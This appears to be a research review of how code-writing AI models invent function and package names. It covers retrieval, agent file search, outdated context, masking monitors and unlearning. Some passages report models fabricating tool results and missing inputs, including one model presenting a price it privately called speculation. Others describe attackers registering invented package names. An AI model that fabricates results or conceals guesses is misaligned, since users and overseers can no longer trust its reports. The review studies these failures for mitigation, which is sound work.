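$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

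where $v(S)$ is how much the passages in $S$ together raise the log-probability of the correct code. Suppose two passages are useless alone but raise this by 10 together. Added first, a passage contributes 0, and added second, it contributes 10, so each gets a value of 5. A method that tests passages one by one would discard both.

Calculating this exactly for ten passages means running the model on 1,024 combinations. Huo and colleagues instead estimate it from ten tests of single passages. This brings back the original problem, because two passages that have no effect alone get an estimated value of zero. They acknowledge this weakness and partly fix it by generating code with a limited number of combinations and keeping the best. Without this step, exact matches on API calls fell from 53.62% to 36.15% for their smallest model. CodeFilter scored 48.37% on the same tasks, so considering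 passages together seems to help.

All three projects measure tests passed or similarity to the original code, and none counts invented names. They use models from around 2023, such as StarCoder and CodeLlama, and newer models may be better at ignoring useless code.

### Index search against file search

The methods so far mostly prepare an index or use a fixed rule to compare passages. Many coding agents instead search the files directly with tools such as `grep`, which lists every line that contains a given string. According to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), most commercial assistants, including Claude Code, use this design because it is simple and works in any programming language. But plain text doesn't directly show which function calls which, or where a class inherits its methods from, so the agent has to work this out over several searches.

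In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote about ten text searches from the code before the gap, and a program ran them once. This beat every index or graph method in the table above, though it only narrowly beat the trained retriever. It worked because the surrounding code usually contains a clue, even if the missing name is unknown. In one task, a program has to call a method of `self.deck`. A search for `Deck` finds the class and its methods, while GraphCoder ranked unrelated logging code first and the class ninth. In the shop, `from billing.prices import` already contains the word to search for.

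A text search for a common word such as `init` or `config` can return so many matches that the useful one gets lost. Wang and colleagues examined 643 tasks that another method solved and text searches didn't. In roughly three quarters of them, the searches had found the useful code, but it ranked too low or reached the model in fragments. Improving the ranking and merging overlapping passages raised exact matches in Python from 38.61% to 42.29%.

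Part of the advantage comes from letting the model write the query, whatever tool runs it. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), a small model used a semantic search tool to find the files relevant to a bug report. Its own short queries found the right files more reliably than the full bug report did as a single query to the same tool, even though the researchers favored the single query by using the answer to pick the best files from its results. The study measured only whether the agent found the files, not what it then wrote.

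Two direct comparisons of index and file search disagree. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, asked agents questions about whole projects. The agents answered 65.2% correctly with an index and 46.2% with file search, and each correct answer cost more than twice as much with file search. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, found that text search generally beat an index of embeddings, but their agents searched old conversations instead of code.

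The lower score in Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' study may have little to do with searching files. The main agent had a second agent search the files and saw only its summary. The largest group of failures, 41.8%, occurred in this exchange, and they usually ended in a confident wrong answer. In a coding task, the second agent might open `prices.py` but leave `gross_total()` out of its summary. The main agent would then have to guess, even though the second agent had read the definition. The study graded answers to questions, so it doesn't measure how often this produces invented code.

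Agents can also start from an index search and continue on their own. In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a list of possibly relevant files before it began work on 500 real software issues. The precision column shows the share of listed files that were relevant, measured on a separate set of issues.

| Source of the file list | Precision | Issues resolved | Tokens per resolved issue |
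|---|---|---|---|
| No list | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| Keyword search | 37.5% | 25.2% | 763,000 |
| Embeddings | 44.5% | 25.8% | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep, a trained search agent | 67.7% | 27.0% | 514,000 |

As in CloudAPIBench, poor retrieval was worse than none, but here it mostly wasted effort. The number of resolved issues changed by at most six, which is not much more than such scores vary between runs. An agent that gets the wrong file can open another, whereas the models in CloudAPIBench had to answer with what they were given. The share of resolved issues is again a measure of success.

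The closest comparison on real repairs is a small test of Claude Opus 4.6 on nine bugs in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. An engineer ran the test, and the CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes, published it in May 2026. The agents could search an index, a local copy of the files, or both. Index search was the fastest, averaging 1 minute 16 seconds, against about 2 minutes 25 seconds for the other two. Using both took the most tokens, 264,000 per bug compared with just under 190,000 for either alone.

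The engineer graded each repair against the one human developers had proposed, but the article gives no scores for the three set-ups and doesn't count invented names. Its main finding is that the agents often found the right code but still produced incomplete repairs. For instance, an agent using only index search corrected one sorting function but missed a second that needed the same change. All three set-ups did well when a bug report named the exact file and function.

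In one repair, the agents in all three set-ups added a new field, `Attempt`, when they could have used an existing one called `RestartCount`. This isn't fabrication, because the field exists once the agent has added it. An agent in the shop could do the same by writing its own `total_with_tax()`. The program would run and every name would resolve, but the shop would have two functions that add tax, and someone might later change one without changing the other.

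## Experiments with missing, outdated or overflowing context

Even a good search tool sometimes fails to return the definition the model needs, returns an old version of it, or returns so much other material that the model overlooks it. Most of the evidence on missing context comes from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models, and little of it involves code. The best experiment on outdated context involves code but is small.

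### Missing files and tools

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model with two sets of safeguards, describes two tests of 500 prompts each. In the first, each prompt asks the model to run code, read a file, run a shell command or query a database, but the model has no tools. To answer honestly, the model must point out that it lacks them. An answer counts as a hallucination if the model invents a result and leads the user to believe that a tool produced it.

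In the second test, the prompt refers to something missing, such as a file that wasn't attached, the contents of an empty template slot or a conversation that never took place. In the shop, a programmer might write "use the tax function in the attached file" but forget to attach `prices.py`. The honest response is to ask for what is missing.

Anthropic reports the share of answers *without* a fabrication, which is 82% to 95% for these models. The table shows the share of answers with a fabrication.

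| Model | Missing tool | Missing reference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 15% | 6% |

With 500 prompts, chance alone can move each figure by two or three percentage points, so the gap between 13% and 15% means little. But Mythos 5, the newest of the four, clearly invented missing references more often than the others. The rates for missing tools are probably higher than on ordinary requests, because Anthropic built that test from prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had hallucinated.

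False claims about tools seem much rarer when the model has tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often a model's final account of a training task contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The automatic check flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are higher. But they would have to be many times higher to match the rates in the table.

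### Gaps that the prompt doesn't reveal

Anthropic links Mythos 5's results to a greater tendency to answer, which also produced more correct answers on factual questions, but this can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares several models on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions answered from memory. In the table below, the last column divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it didn't answer correctly. This gives a rough estimate of how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer.

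| Model | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 20.9% | 5.7% | 79% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 21.7% | about 7% | about 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.2% | about 21% | about 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.5% | 26.6% | 50% |

Mythos Preview guessed almost as readily as Mythos 5 on these questions, yet it was the best of its group at noticing a missing reference. The ranking was different again on a test of false premises, in which Anthropic asked models whether a made-up thing exists and, separately, how people usually apply it. A model got credit only if it rejected the premise both times. Opus 4.8 did best and Mythos 5 came second, ahead of Mythos Preview. A model's tendency to invent things seems to vary with the situation.

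A model can detect a missing attachment more easily than a gap in its own knowledge. If a prompt mentions an attachment, the model can check whether its input contains one. With a factual question, it has to judge from memory whether it knows the answer. The models invented something in fewer than one in five of the prompts with a missing reference, but gave a wrong answer to at least half of the factual questions they couldn't answer correctly. Some of those wrong answers came from false information the model had learned, so the real difference in fabrication is smaller.

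When a project definition is missing from the context, the request usually gives no sign of it. The shop's programmer asks for the amount due, including tax, and doesn't mention `prices.py`. The assistant can notice that something is missing only if it infers that a shop must already have a function for this, so the low rates for missing attachments probably understate how often models invent project-specific names.

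Another test in Anthropic's card is closer to programming. The user asks for the exact command to run a tool that the model never saw in training and can't look up. Mythos 5 never gave a confident wrong answer. But the user asks only for the command, so the model can decline before writing anything, whereas a code assistant usually needs an unknown name partway through writing a program.

None of these tests silently removes a needed definition from a real project and then counts the invented names. The closest is one condition of the experiment on outdated code, described below.

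### Tasks that demand an answer anyway

Anthropic reviewed tens of thousands of transcripts from Sonnet 5's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. It found a clear increase in invented information during this stage, especially when a task was otherwise impossible to solve. The model also filled in missing inputs without telling the user.

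In one transcript, a user asked for the total price of three water heaters and wanted only the dollar figure. The model could not access the price lists, which were online. Its reasoning described the estimate as "pure speculation" and included candidate totals of $8,200, $8,700 and $7,497 before it answered $8,400.

One would expect this if training rewards answering more than admitting that no answer is possible, as Kalai and colleagues argue. However, the card doesn't measure the increase or test its cause, and Anthropic also flagged the second half of this training run as unhealthy. Despite the increase during training, the finished model was better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, at not inventing missing inputs in simulated conversations.

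Like an import statement, the water-heater request has a format with no place to express doubt. A code assistant can still put a warning in a comment or in the message that accompanies the code, but Dasu and colleagues found that models sometimes add such a warning and write the impossible code anyway.

The model in this transcript evidently had the information that its answer was a guess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a similar finding from a model's internal activity. Researchers took transcripts that automatic monitors had flagged as concerning and used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into short descriptions. One recurring pattern was that this activity represented a fact as fabricated while the model was writing it. The researchers mostly looked at an early version of Opus 5 and at transcripts selected for bad behaviour, so the finding doesn't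 show how common this is.

If many invented function names arise this way, supplying `prices.py` would prevent them, but the model would still behave the same way the next time a file is missing. Training could change that behaviour. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with each model and had another model grade the behaviour. Mythos 5.1 invented or misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less than previous models. The grades are useful only for comparing models, and they cover much more than code.

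### Context that is related but incomplete

In *Sufficient Context*, the question-answering study by Joren and colleagues, models abstained less once they received retrieved documents. The study also reports separately on documents that lack the answer. It defines sufficient context as context that contains all the information needed for a definitive answer.

When the context was insufficient, large models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The effect was strongest for Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. Questions for which a search finds too little are probably harder than average, which may explain some of the difference. But that alone can't easily explain a sixfold rise, so the result supports the hypothesis that partial context makes guessing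 worse, at least for that model. Insufficient context also sometimes gave a model enough of a hint to reach the right answer.

The study did not test code, where there are reasons to expect a different result. A document that nearly answers a question often contains a plausible wrong answer, such as the right figure for the wrong year. The equivalent in the shop's code is a file that defines `net_total()` but not `gross_total()`. A model that copies `net_total()` has made a mistake but hasn't invented anything. The file also shows how the shop's programmers name things, which makes a guessed name more likely to be right.

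The closest coding result comes from Le Quang and colleagues' unit tests in Go, but it doesn't settle the question because it can't isolate the functions that the added file left undefined.

An agent's context is often incomplete because the agent stopped reading. Anthropic writes that Claude will often cut corners when asked about code, guessing what it does from variable names. To test this, researchers asked seemingly easy questions about a codebase that required following function calls through several files. Mythos 5 got all but one right. Anthropic describes this and similar tests as simple "toy" evaluations. In a large project, following every call takes much longer, and an agent has more opportunities to stop before reading a file it needs.

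### Outdated signatures

A search index or saved copy of a project's code can become outdated when the project changes. Weng and colleagues tested what happens when a model receives project code that was correct until the latest change. They searched the history of five public Python projects (click, flask, httpx, requests and rich) for changes to a function's signature, and kept 17 of the 31 they found.

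For each change, a model had to complete a short function that calls the altered one. The prompt included the new version of the altered function, the old version, both or neither. It didn't reveal which version was current, and the snippets had neutral labels. The researchers discarded the results of a first run, in which the labels contained clues about which code was old, and repeated the experiment. They compared each call with patterns for the old and new signatures.

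The table shows how many of the 17 completions matched each signature. The rest matched neither.

| Code in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: old | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: new | GPT-4.1-mini: old | GPT-4.1-mini: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 0 | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| Old version | 15 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that outdated code actively misleads models, and it did change the kind of error the models made. They usually reproduced the old signature when given the old snippet, but almost never matched either signature without a snippet. However, the number of correct calls was close to zero in both conditions, so for functions the models didn't know, outdated code was hardly worse than no code.

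An outdated snippet can do more damage when the model already knows the function. The only call that either model got right without a snippet was `Session.get` from requests, a popular library for fetching web pages. When given the old version of that function, Qwen switched to the old signature, but GPT-4.1-mini did not. This is a single case, but it fits Jain and colleagues' finding that wrong documents do the most harm for common APIs.

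The condition with neither version comes closest of these experiments to silently removing a needed definition. For both models, 16 of the 17 completions failed, but the study doesn't classify the failures further. Some may contain invented calls, others may avoid the function, and a few may be valid code that the patterns didn't recognise. The result confirms that the models needed the definition, but doesn't show how often they guessed without it.

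Most of the obsolete calls weren't fabrications either. The researchers sorted the 28 calls that the two models made with only the old version in the prompt:

- 22 left out an argument that the new version requires.
- 5 passed an argument that the new version no longer accepts.
- 1 came with its own copy of the old function.

Only the five calls with an obsolete argument refer to something that no longer exists. The 22 calls with a missing argument use an existing function incorrectly. Renamed or deleted functions would test fabrication better, but the study includes only changed signatures. If the shop renamed `gross_total()` to `total_incl_tax()`, a model that saw only the old file would presumably still use the old name and so call a function that no longer exists.

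### When old and new code are both present

Adding the new version next to the old one prevented most of the obsolete calls, which fell from 15 to 4 for Qwen and from 13 to 5 for GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the snippets did not change these totals. GPT-4.1-mini failed on the same five functions in both orders. Qwen failed on two functions in both orders, and its other two failures were on different functions in each order.

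This is better than one would expect, because nothing in the prompt identifies the current version. A model that picked a snippet at random would use the old one eight or nine times out of 17. The experiment doesn't show how the models chose. The unfinished function may fit the new signature better, for example because it already has a variable for the added argument. Or the models may tend to use the longer signature, which would usually be the new one, since most of the changes seem to have added an argument.

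One of Qwen's failures is consistent with a tendency to use the longer signature. The function `_nullpager` in click went from three arguments to two, and Qwen used the old three-argument version whichever snippet came first. If models do have this tendency, adding the current code would help less when a project has removed an argument. One function isn't enough to establish the tendency.

Coding agents can easily end up with both versions in their input. For example, an agent might read `prices.py`, then read it again after a colleague has changed it. The old text remains in the session above the new text. Unlike the models in the experiment, the agent can tell from the order of events which version is newer. But if it doesn't read the file a second time, it has only the old version, like a model that received only the old snippet.

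### How far the result applies

The effect of outdated code is too large to be chance, but a sample of 17 functions is too small to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of obsolete calls run from 66% to 97% for Qwen and from 53% to 90% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models made obsolete calls for 12 of the functions, and only one model did for another four.

The choice of functions also favours a large effect for Qwen, because Weng and colleagues kept only functions that Qwen had called correctly when it saw the new version. Without this filter, the old snippet misled Qwen on 15 of 19 functions (79%, compared with 88% with the filter).

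The pattern matching may miss some obsolete calls. For one httpx function, neither model appeared to use the old signature when given only the old version, but Qwen did when given both versions with the old one first. The researchers suspect the pattern was too strict to match another way of writing the same call.

The prompt matters more than any of this, because it told the models to use the retrieved code and didn't name the target version. In earlier trials, strong models mostly ignored misleading snippets when the task named the intended API or library version. The researchers therefore treat their result as an upper limit on how often outdated code misleads a model. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and neither could open the current file to check.

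### Wrong examples that the model can check

Newer models with tools can recover from a wrong example. In another version of Anthropic's test with an unfamiliar command-line tool, the user quotes a teammate's slightly wrong command, but this time the model can look up the right syntax. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first and then run a correct command. Mythos 5 was more likely to run the teammate's command and correct it after it failed.

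Both approaches can end with the right command, so a test that checks only the final result might not distinguish them. They differ in how much the model relies on its context and in risk, because a wrong command may cause harm instead of failing. Anthropic later used a version of the test in which the commands could change the state of a system. Claude Opus 5 scored close to the maximum and higher than all previous Claude models.

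Mythos 5 never gave a confident wrong answer in the version of the test where it had no information to work from, but in the other version it was too quick to accept a wrong example from a colleague. A model that has learned to admit ignorance may still trust bad context. The shop's assistant, for example, might ask for a missing `prices.py` but still use `total_with_tax()` if a colleague's note recommends it.

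### Long sessions and summaries

A long session can produce all of these problems at once. As the session approaches the limit of the context window, the program running the agent has to drop old material or replace it with a summary, which developers call *compaction*. Suppose an agent reads `prices.py` early in the session, and the summary later keeps only "`prices.py` calculates tax". The agent has read the definition of `gross_total`, but that name is no longer in its input.

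The agent can reopen the file and lose nothing. It can also guess, perhaps more readily than before, because the summary makes it look as if the file has already been dealt with. A worse case is that the model, which writes the summary, puts a wrong name such as `total_with_tax()` there from memory. The invented name would then be in the context for every later step. This would resemble requests in which a user names a package that doesn't exist, except that the model would have supplied the false name.

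Even before any compaction, a model may make less use of a definition in a very long input than of the same definition in a short one. This would raise the disregard rate $d$, whereas dropping a definition during compaction lowers the coverage $c$. Better summaries would improve coverage but would not necessarily reduce the disregard rate.

There is little evidence on how often any of this leads to invented names. Anthropic notes that compaction can change how models act. Its simulated audits include compaction but cover long sessions less thoroughly than short ones, and it lists very long sessions among their blind spots. Its tests of careful investigation are also fairly short, which Anthropic concedes makes them less predictive of long sessions, where such failures are most likely. Neither card gives counts of invented names before and after a summary.

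In Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' question-answering experiment, many failures arose where one agent saw only another's summary of the files. This is an indirect hint that compaction could cause similar failures, because the agent then works from a summary of the earlier part of the session. But after compaction the agent can usually reopen the files itself.

A direct test would stop an agent just before it needs a project-specific name and let it continue in three ways: with the full session, with a summary, and with the summary plus the one missing definition. If the agent invented fewer names with the added definition than with the summary alone, the summary had dropped something the agent needed and didn't look up. If it also invented fewer names than with the full session, the length of the session was also causing errors. The count would have to include names that the agent later corrected.

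## Checking names, and training models not to invent them

Project code in the prompt gives a model the right names to copy, but the model doesn't always copy them. In Chen and colleagues' Huawei test, small models still got 44% of calls wrong when the prompt included a list of valid APIs. Two other remedies don't rely on the prompt. One checks the names a model writes against the project or the package registry, either as the model writes them or afterwards. The other trains the model further.

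### Blocking invented names during writing

Chen and colleagues developed MARIN, which uses *constrained decoding*, in which a program rules out some of the possible next tokens at each step. MARIN first analyses the project to find which methods the code can call at the point the model has reached. It then splits the method names into tokens and arranges them in a *prefix tree*, where names that begin with the same tokens share a branch.

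In their example, the simulation in which a character may react to an event, the unfinished line ends in `reaction.`, and the paper lists four valid methods here: `getCurrentActivity()`, `setCurrentActivity()`, `setReact()` and `willReact()`. The tree therefore starts with `get`, `set` and `will`. MARIN *masks* every other token, so the model can't choose it, however probable it is. The model's guess without project code, `isReacting()`, fails at the first token. Its guess with retrieved code, `getReact()`, gets as far as `get`, but then only `Current` can follow. After `will`, the tree allows only `Re` and then `act`. MARIN also records whether a method takes arguments. `willReact()` takes none, so the model has to close the brackets immediately.

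The same example shows a weakness of masking. With retrieved code, the model's most likely first token was `get`, at about 41%. The tree permits `get`, so with a mask alone the model would have produced `getCurrentActivity()`, a real method but the wrong one here. MARIN avoids this by also adding project information to the prompt, mainly signatures from the imported files and the list of valid methods. With both the mask and this information, the model gave `will` a probability of about 99%.

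Chen and colleagues tested MARIN on APIHulBench, the collection of Java calls from their main experiment. The calls come from projects dating from mid-2023 to mid-2024, after the training data of many code models ends. Averaged over six models, MARIN's rate of hallucinated calls was 73.56% lower than retrieval's. The measure counts almost any wrong method name, real or invented, so the drop isn't entirely due to less fabrication. The share of calls with the right name rose from about 46% to 87%.

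Most of the improvement came from the prompt, not the mask. The table shows approximate hallucination rates for calls in the first half of a function, calculated from the paper's averages.

| Prompt | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished function only | 70% | 54% |
| Function and project information | 29% | 17% |

If the mask worked as described in all conditions, every name in the right-hand column exists, so the 54% must be mostly real methods that were wrong for the task. A mask can stop a model from inventing a name, but the model still needs context to choose well among the real ones.

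MARIN added about 0.02 seconds per call, while retrieval added roughly half a second or more. On Huawei's internal projects, MARIN reduced the hallucination rate to about 25%, compared with 60% for retrieval.

### Monitors for Java objects and for packages

Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*, used a similar mask two years before MARIN. Their *monitor* waits until the code ends in an object followed by a dot. It then gets the names that are valid for that object from static analysis, which also fills the completion menu in a programmer's editor. The model has a score $\ell$ for every possible next token, and the monitor changes the resulting probabilities to

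$$p = \text{softmax}(\ell \oplus m)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for tokens that continue a valid name and 0 for all others. The operation $\oplus$ replaces the score of every token marked 0 with a large negative number, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After each token, the monitor discards the names that no longer fit. When the name is complete, the monitor goes back to waiting.

In one example, a model has to continue from a call that returns a `ServerNode.Builder`, a class defined in another file. SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the much larger text-davinci-003 both wrote `host` and `port`, which this class doesn't have. With the monitor, SantaCoder wrote the correct names. The analysis also covers code that tools generate while building the project, which a search of the repository could miss because it may not be stored there.

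The researchers had models complete methods from 100 Java projects that became public after the models' training data ended. The table gives SantaCoder's compilation rates with six attempts per task.

| Material in the prompt | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Code before the gap | 60.0% | 73.0% |
| Code before the gap, and the types its class uses | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| Code before and after the gap | 68.2% | 80.2% |
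| Code before and after the gap, and the types its class uses | 71.0% | 80.3% |

With the monitor and only the code before the gap, SantaCoder did better than text-davinci-003 without a monitor (62.7%). The monitor's benefit shrank from 13 to 9 percentage points as the prompt grew, presumably because the added context already prevented some invented names. Even the fullest prompt in this test left some bad names for the monitor to block. Roughly a fifth of the completions still failed to compile. The monitor controls only names that follow a dot, so an undefined variable or a wrong argument can get past it.

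*PackMonitor* applies masking to packages. It compiles a list of 706,618 PyPI names into an automaton, which records the characters that may follow each partial name. When the model begins a `pip install` command in a block of code, PackMonitor blocks every token that cannot lead to a listed name. Compiling the list takes 4.4 seconds, so PackMonitor does this once and loads a saved copy afterward. With the saved copy, answers took 7% to 28% longer than without the mask.

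In the main test, the five models invented between 3% and 8% of the packages they recommended. *PackMonitor* reduced this to zero for all five. It also reached zero on prompts from the 2024 package study, where fine-tuning had left some inventions. The same list defined both the permitted names and the correct ones, so these results are less impressive than they sound. The models' HumanEval scores didn't change, but those problems ask for short functions and rarely call for an install command, so the mask had few chances to lower the scores.

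The result also covers only install commands, so a model can still invent a package in an import statement or a dependency file. The test checked whether a package existed, not whether it suited the task. In one of the paper's examples, a model suggests `google-protobuf`, probably because Python programs import `google.protobuf`, but the actual package is called `protobuf`. The model may already have written `google-` by the time the mask blocks the wrong ending, and it can't go back. It then has to finish with another package whose name starts that way, such as `google-auth`, which deals with logins.

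### Completion tools that hide suggestions

Showing nothing is a simpler option for a tool that completes code as a programmer types. The programmer keeps typing and loses very little.

Google has used this option for years. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) describes a tool that more than 10,000 of the company's programmers used. A small language model suggests the rest of a line. A *semantic engine*, a compiler-like program with access to the whole codebase, then checks whether the objects exist, whether the calls have the right number of arguments and whether the types fit. Both steps must finish within 100 milliseconds.

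In Go, about 8% of the suggestions contained compilation errors, and the checks removed 80% of these. If the checks removed nothing else, about 1.7% of the remaining suggestions still had compilation errors. The figures don't separate invented names from other errors.

The acceptance rate for single-line suggestions rose by a factor of 1.9 in the first six weeks with the checks, compared with 1.3 in languages without them. Removing bad suggestions can't directly explain this difference. In Go, the checks removed about 6.4% of suggestions, which would raise the acceptance rate by only about 7% even if programmers would have rejected every one of them. Tabachnyk and Nikolov suspect that programmers came to trust the tool more. That is plausible, but the languages may also have differed in other ways.

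Google later moved to a larger model with more context. Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* that programmers accepted 45% of suggestions in March 2025, up from 25–34% in 2022. In a randomised test, adding recent edits and similar snippets from open files raised the acceptance rate by 5%. Acceptance is only indirect evidence about fabrication, since programmers also reject suggestions whose names are all real.

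JetBrains, which makes programming editors, has a stricter filter. In *Full Line Code Completion*, Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues (2024) describe a model with 100 million parameters that runs on the user's computer. The tool drops suggestions with unresolved names, mismatched types or the wrong number of arguments, and hides any that it can't check in time. JetBrains found that this filtering removed only 1% of the valuable suggestions.

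The 1% figure measures how many good suggestions the filter hides, not how many bad ones it lets through, so it doesn't support Semenkin and colleagues' description of the result as "suggesting only valid code". Programmers writing Python accepted 38% of the tool's suggestions, and the share of code they wrote with any kind of completion rose from 17% to 22%. JetBrains still offered local completion in 2026 alongside larger server-based models, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026).

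### What static analysis misses in Python

Python is difficult for such filters, and static tools missed many of the invented library features in Miranda-Pena and colleagues' tests. The researchers examined 600 failures by hand and recorded how many the type checkers Mypy and Pyright had flagged, how many of those they had flagged for the right reason, and how many failures a better static tool could plausibly detect.

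| Task collection | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

In Odex, most of the flagged programs were failures that the tools caught by luck, when they reported a problem other than the one that made the program fail. The figures in the last column are based on the researchers' judgment and may be too low for real inventions, because the sample also includes failures caused by unclear tasks or faulty tests.

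Many of the misses involve types. The same calculation can return one kind of object for one column of a data table and another kind for two columns, and the two kinds have different methods. A tool that loses track of the type can't tell whether a method exists. The library descriptions that these tools use are also incomplete. For example, because the description of NumPy's `random.choice` didn't specify the type, Mypy and Pyright missed a call that gave the function a list of pairs instead of the one-dimensional list it needs.

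False alarms are common too. Only 34% of the GPT-4 programs that Pyright flagged on BigCodeBench failed. A completion tool that hid everything Pyright flagged there would lose far more than JetBrains' 1%, although JetBrains has the easier job of checking single lines inside a real project.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also tried masking in Python, using a grammar they generated from the libraries' documentation. They tested three small models on three collections of tasks. The rate of invented features fell in six of the nine combinations and rose in three, while the share of answers that passed the tests fell in six of the nine. The grammar recognises a call such as `np.mean` by the library's name or usual abbreviation, but it doesn't track objects the program created earlier. MARIN and Agrawal's monitor could rely on Java's object types, which are usually known before the program runs.

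Detecting an invented name doesn't supply the right one. The researchers gave failed programs and their errors to another model, o3-mini, to repair, with or without a type checker's output, and more programs ran afterwards. On DS-1000, invented names also became a smaller share of the remaining errors for all six models. But on BigCodeBench that share mostly changed little, and on Odex it rose for all three small models. A type checker can report that `total_with_tax` doesn't exist, but unless somebody adds `prices.py` to the prompt, the repairing model also has to guess the right name.

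### Real names that are wrong or dangerous

Suppose the shop's `prices.py` defines only `gross_total()` and `net_total()`. With a mask, the model can complete the line `from billing.prices import` only with one of these names. This helps because the model may find the right name without having seen the file. But if it picks `net_total()`, the program runs and prints a receipt without tax. That mistake may go unnoticed, whereas the invented `total_with_tax()` would have stopped the program with an error.

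The problem is worse if the project has no suitable function. If the model needs a function that applies a voucher and nobody has written one, the mask will still make it choose a name from the file. Agrawal and colleagues' monitor stops only if it finds no valid names. A filter that hides the suggestion avoids this problem but leaves the programmer without an answer.

An attacker may have registered an invented package name, as happened with at least one of the names Churilov collected. A registry check passes such a package because it exists. *PackMonitor* recommends updating the list of names regularly so that the model can use new packages, but each update also lets in whatever attackers have registered since the last one. An old list excludes both the new packages and the attackers' recent ones. The program also accepts custom lists, so the shop could allow only packages that someone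 has reviewed, but this would block every good package that nobody has reviewed yet.

### Unlearning invented packages

A check has to run every time the model writes code. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, argue for changing the model instead. They adapt *unlearning*, a kind of training that developers normally use to make a model forget particular material, such as private data. Here the aim is to make it stop inventing packages. The method repeats four steps:

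1. The model answers programming questions that tend to produce invented packages, and then lists the packages its answer needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of the PyPI index.
3. Training makes the real names more probable and the invented ones less probable, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
4. When a question no longer produces inventions, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process starts again.

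The third step minimises a sum of three losses, each of which applies to different tokens in the same answer:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{real}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{invented}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{other}}$$

The weights $\lambda$ are 1, 1.25 and 1. $L_{\text{real}}$ and $L_{\text{other}}$ are the usual training loss, which falls as a token becomes more probable. The loss for invented names is

$$L_{\text{invented}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

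where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the invented name, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability for it, $\beta$ sets the strength, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss approaches zero once the name has become much less probable than it was originally. Training then stops pushing, which matters because simpler methods that keep pushing can damage the whole model.

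The table shows what share of the packages named by each model were invented, including results with one of the losses left out.

| Training | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% | 27.75% |
| Without suppressing invented names | 12.06% | 24.08% |
| Without reinforcing real names | 12.42% | 7.11% |
| Full method | 2.56% | 6.13% |

The smaller model's average score on four programming benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. That drop is much smaller than the one caused by fine-tuning in the 2024 package study, which lowered DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score by more than 25 percentage points.

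Spracklen and colleagues trained the models on 20 questions, chosen because they had led to many invented packages. The 40 test questions were new to the models, but each was a variant of one of those 20, which made the test easier. The result therefore shows that the improvement holds when the wording changes, but not that the models would invent fewer packages for a task they hadn't practised.

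One example suggests what the models learned. Asked about a web framework that supports the WSGI and ASGI standards, a model at first named the packages `wsgi` and `asgi`, which don't exist. During training, these names became very improbable, and `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` became almost certain. The model had learned better answers to this question, but not all of them are useful, since `wsgiref` comes with Python and programmers don't need to install it. The training only rewards names in the index.

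An attacker can exploit this reward by registering an invented name before the researchers save their copy of the index. Training then reinforces the name instead of suppressing it. Removing the package from the list is enough to fix a check, but a model that has already been trained would still tend to suggest it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore advise using an index that someone has audited for such packages.

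### Lowering the guess rate

Checks and training act on different parts of the formula $f = (1-c)\,g + c\,d$. If a check catches a share $k$ of the invented names, the rate that reaches the user is

$$f_{\text{user}} = (1-k)\,[(1-c)\,g + c\,d]$$

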